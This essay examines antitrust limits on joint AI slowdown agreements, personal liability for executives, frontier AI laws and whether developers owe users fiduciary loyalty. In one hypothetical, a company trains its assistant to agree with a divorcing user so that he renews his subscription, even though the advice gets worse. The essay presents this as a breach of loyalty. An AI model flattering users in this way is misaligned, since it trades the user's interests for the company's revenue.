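The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its roughly 69,000 members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so a town that wanted a bridge could not compare prices. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and that people might die. The Supreme Court refused to weigh this danger against the harm to competition. It held that antitrust law "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", so the society would have to persuade Congress if engineering needed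 protection from competition.

The Court accepted that ethical norms can be lawful when they regulate and promote competition. If Tarn and its competitors agreed on how to test a sensor, customers could compare heaters more easily, and each firm could still try to make the best one. But an agreement not to launch any heater before spring would leave customers with fewer heaters to choose from that winter.

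On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in California, alleging that Amodei's essay and his competitors' replies amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" is also useful to their case.

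The companies have good defenses. Public support for a proposal is not necessarily an agreement to carry it out, and courts do not infer a conspiracy merely because competitors behave alike. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would restrain them all. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support and asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks. The plaintiffs will have trouble if they can show only that four executives publicly agreed that some action was needed.

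Whether the law should allow such agreements is a separate question. An agreement would stop less careful competitors from cancelling out one manager's restraint, and it would mostly protect third parties, whose losses are not reflected in subscription prices. But a cartel can nearly always find a public-spirited reason for doing less. The engineers' rule also protected their fees, and a joint slowdown might protect the leading developers from newer ones. The Court's 1978 answer sensibly leaves the question to Congress, which can hear from people outside the industry, but Congress may do nothing. AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026) reports that Trump rejected the calls for regulation, while Altman said that work on common safety requirements need not wait for an exemption.

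Altman is probably right about much of that work. An agreed speed limit carries far more legal risk than a shared method of testing or a rule that managers must not mislead their boards, because only the speed limit restricts what a company sells. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thinks that even exchanging information about safety may carry some legal risk, and that companies need a third party to handle the exchange.

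Antitrust law also restricts the penalties that a profession can use. Chief executives could each refuse to hire a manager whom a board had dismissed for lying, but agreeing with one another to refuse would be risky. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle claims that they had agreed not to recruit one another's engineers. Official bodies face the risk too. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, tried to drive cheaper teeth whiteners out of business. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board could claim immunity from antitrust law only if the state actively supervised it. If AI managers want the power to exclude one another, they will need a government to grant it and supervise its use.

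### Bankers who answer by name

Britain has done something similar for the people who run its banks. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. In response, Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016. A regulator must approve each senior manager before he takes the job, and a written statement sets out what he is responsible for. When the bank breaks a rule in his area, the regulator can fine or ban him if it proves that he did not take the steps that a person in his position could reasonably have been expected to take.

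In 2018, for example, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that was not ready, and many of them could not get into their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB properly checked whether its supplier was ready to run the system. An AI manager who approves a release without asking whether the safeguards work makes much the same mistake.

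The regulators have also punished a chief executive for a lack of candour. Jes Staley of Barclays approved a letter that misled them about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They decided to ban him from senior roles in finance, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and set his fine at £1.1 million. In an earlier case they fined him £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter of complaint, but he kept his job. Unlike the Dutch disciplinary committee, which relies mostly on employers' reports, a British regulator can start a case against the person in charge.

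There is little evidence on whether the regime changes behaviour. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. But firms are unlikely to tell their regulator that its rules don't work, and the survey did not compare them with similar firms outside the regime. Regulators have fined few senior managers, which could mean that the threat of fines deters misconduct or that regulators seldom act on it. In 2025 the Treasury proposed making the regime cheaper and taking its certification rules for less senior staff out of legislation.

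American law has a harsher precedent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the criminal conviction of John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with some 36,000 employees, because rats had got into food at a warehouse in Baltimore. He was fined $250. Park had delegated the cleaning to subordinates, who neglected it. The Court held that delegation did not excuse someone who had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to do so, although Park could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

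A similar regime for AI would apply even to founders who can outvote their shareholders, such as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. The harder part would be deciding what steps were reasonable. Bank regulators can compare an executive with many others who have done the same job, but only a few people have approved the release of a frontier model.

### Most AI law binds the firm

None of the main laws on frontier AI follows the British model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious incidents to the state. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026.

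Three American proposals were pending in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced as a federal version of SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with the other two proposals. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of it would take 18 months to start. None of the measures Transformer describes is aimed at a named executive.

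| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it mainly binds | What can happen after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers regime | In force, for finance only | Named executives | Personal fines and bans |
| SB 53 | In force | The firm | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | In force | The firm | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The firm | Government can block a dangerous model |
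| MONITOR Act | Bill | The firm | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The firm | Government can block a model; developer pays for some harm to outsiders |

It matters a great deal to a hired manager whether he or his company is fined. Suppose Lund owns 1 million of the 17 billion shares in a company with annual revenue of $46 billion, roughly Anthropic's figures. The largest EU fine would be about $1.4 billion, and his part of the loss would be about $80,000, close to what Abarca paid after a far smaller fine on TSB. The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 would cost him about $60. A fine on the company will therefore worry Lund mainly if he expects the board to blame him, and a founder who controls the board need not expect that.

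Fines on firms are still useful because a company can pay for large harms that no individual could, and directors who fear a billion-dollar fine will ask their chief executive more questions. Personal liability could also make managers too cautious or encourage them to put less in writing. Unlike fines or personal liability, a power to block a release can prevent the harm regardless of what the manager stands to lose.

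In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he presents them as obligations for companies and says that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei means them as a minimum.

Ball would reward good conduct as well as punish bad. In his proposal, the government authorizes private bodies to certify AI developers that meet a heightened standard of care, and certified companies are protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Lund's company faced a 1 in 100 chance that criminals would use its model to do $100 billion of damage. If courts would otherwise make it pay, the protection would be worth as much as $1 billion to the company, which could lose it by cutting corners.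 But the hospitals would then bear the damage themselves, so the scheme's value depends on the standard the company has to meet. Certifiers would compete for business, which might lead to better standards or easier ones. Ball includes safeguards against easier standards, but his certifiers would judge companies, so a manager could leave a company that had lost its certificate and run another.

### Do developers owe their users loyalty?

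One difficulty in making management a profession was that Lund has no equivalent of a doctor's patients. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that users fill this role for AI developers, at least when they use an assistant over weeks or months. The developer decides how the assistant behaves and what it remembers. Users cannot check those decisions and come to depend on them. Lange accepts that power over someone's interests is not enough to create a fiduciary duty, since employers have it too. In Lange's view, the duty arises because the developer invites the user's trust by designing the assistant to present itself as acting for the user.

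Four duties follow: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Suppose a man has consulted an assistant from Lund's company throughout his divorce. The company discovers that customers renew their subscriptions more often when the assistant agrees with them, even though this makes its advice worse. On Lange's account, Lund would breach the duty of loyalty by training the assistant to win renewals at this man's expense, even if he came to no harm. The company would have to remove the conflict of interest, neutralize it or stop what it was doing.

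This would supply the first thing that Mittelstadt found missing, but it is still an argument for a duty, not settled law. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a serious objection to an earlier version, which the legal scholar Jack Balkin had proposed for social media companies. They pointed out that directors already owe loyalty to stockholders, whose profits may depend on exploiting users. Directors of a public benefit corporation can at least balance stockholders' interests against users' interests, but a duty of loyalty to users would require more than that.

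The duty is also owed only to users, who are not always the people who need protection. It would cover criminals who use Lund's model to attack hospitals, but not the hospitals, which don't use it. A customer may want the model released today, while a stranger would be safer if Lund waited for the filter. Lange limits the argument to what developers owe individual users and leaves conflicts among them for later work. The duty is a promising basis for a norm against manipulating customers, but a much weaker reason to hold back a dangerous model.

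### When the state enforces the norm

If a regulator can ban Lund for releasing a model without reasonable checks, his duty to make those checks is at least partly legal. Under the test of who can release him from a rule, it counts as legal because a legislature can repeal it. But the law often leaves practitioners to fill in the details. To judge what a competent executive would have done, a regulator has to look at what other executives do, much as a court in a negligence case looks at the practice of other surgeons. The rule is still professional to the extent that managers would expect it of one another without the regulator.

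A court can find people careless even if they followed the custom of their trade. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios and missed the weather reports. Most tug owners did not provide radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a precaution. If every AI developer skipped the same test, a court could similarly decide that they had all been careless, though managers would find it harder to reach this conclusion about themselves.

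A norm among managers can still do things that the law cannot easily do. Under SB 53, Lund's company writes its own safety framework, and the state can punish it only for failing to follow that framework. If other managers would think less of Lund for writing a weak one, he has a reason to write a better one. The law also gives little guidance when one competent person puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. Under a norm of candour, Lund would at least have to show his board both estimates before he picked the one that let him release.

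Legal penalties can also damage a norm if they are too small. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for the extra time, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The experiment was small, and chief executives may respond differently from parents. But a company that stands to earn $125 million from an early release could easily treat a $1 million penalty as the price of releasing early, and its managers might then no longer feel they had done anything wrong.
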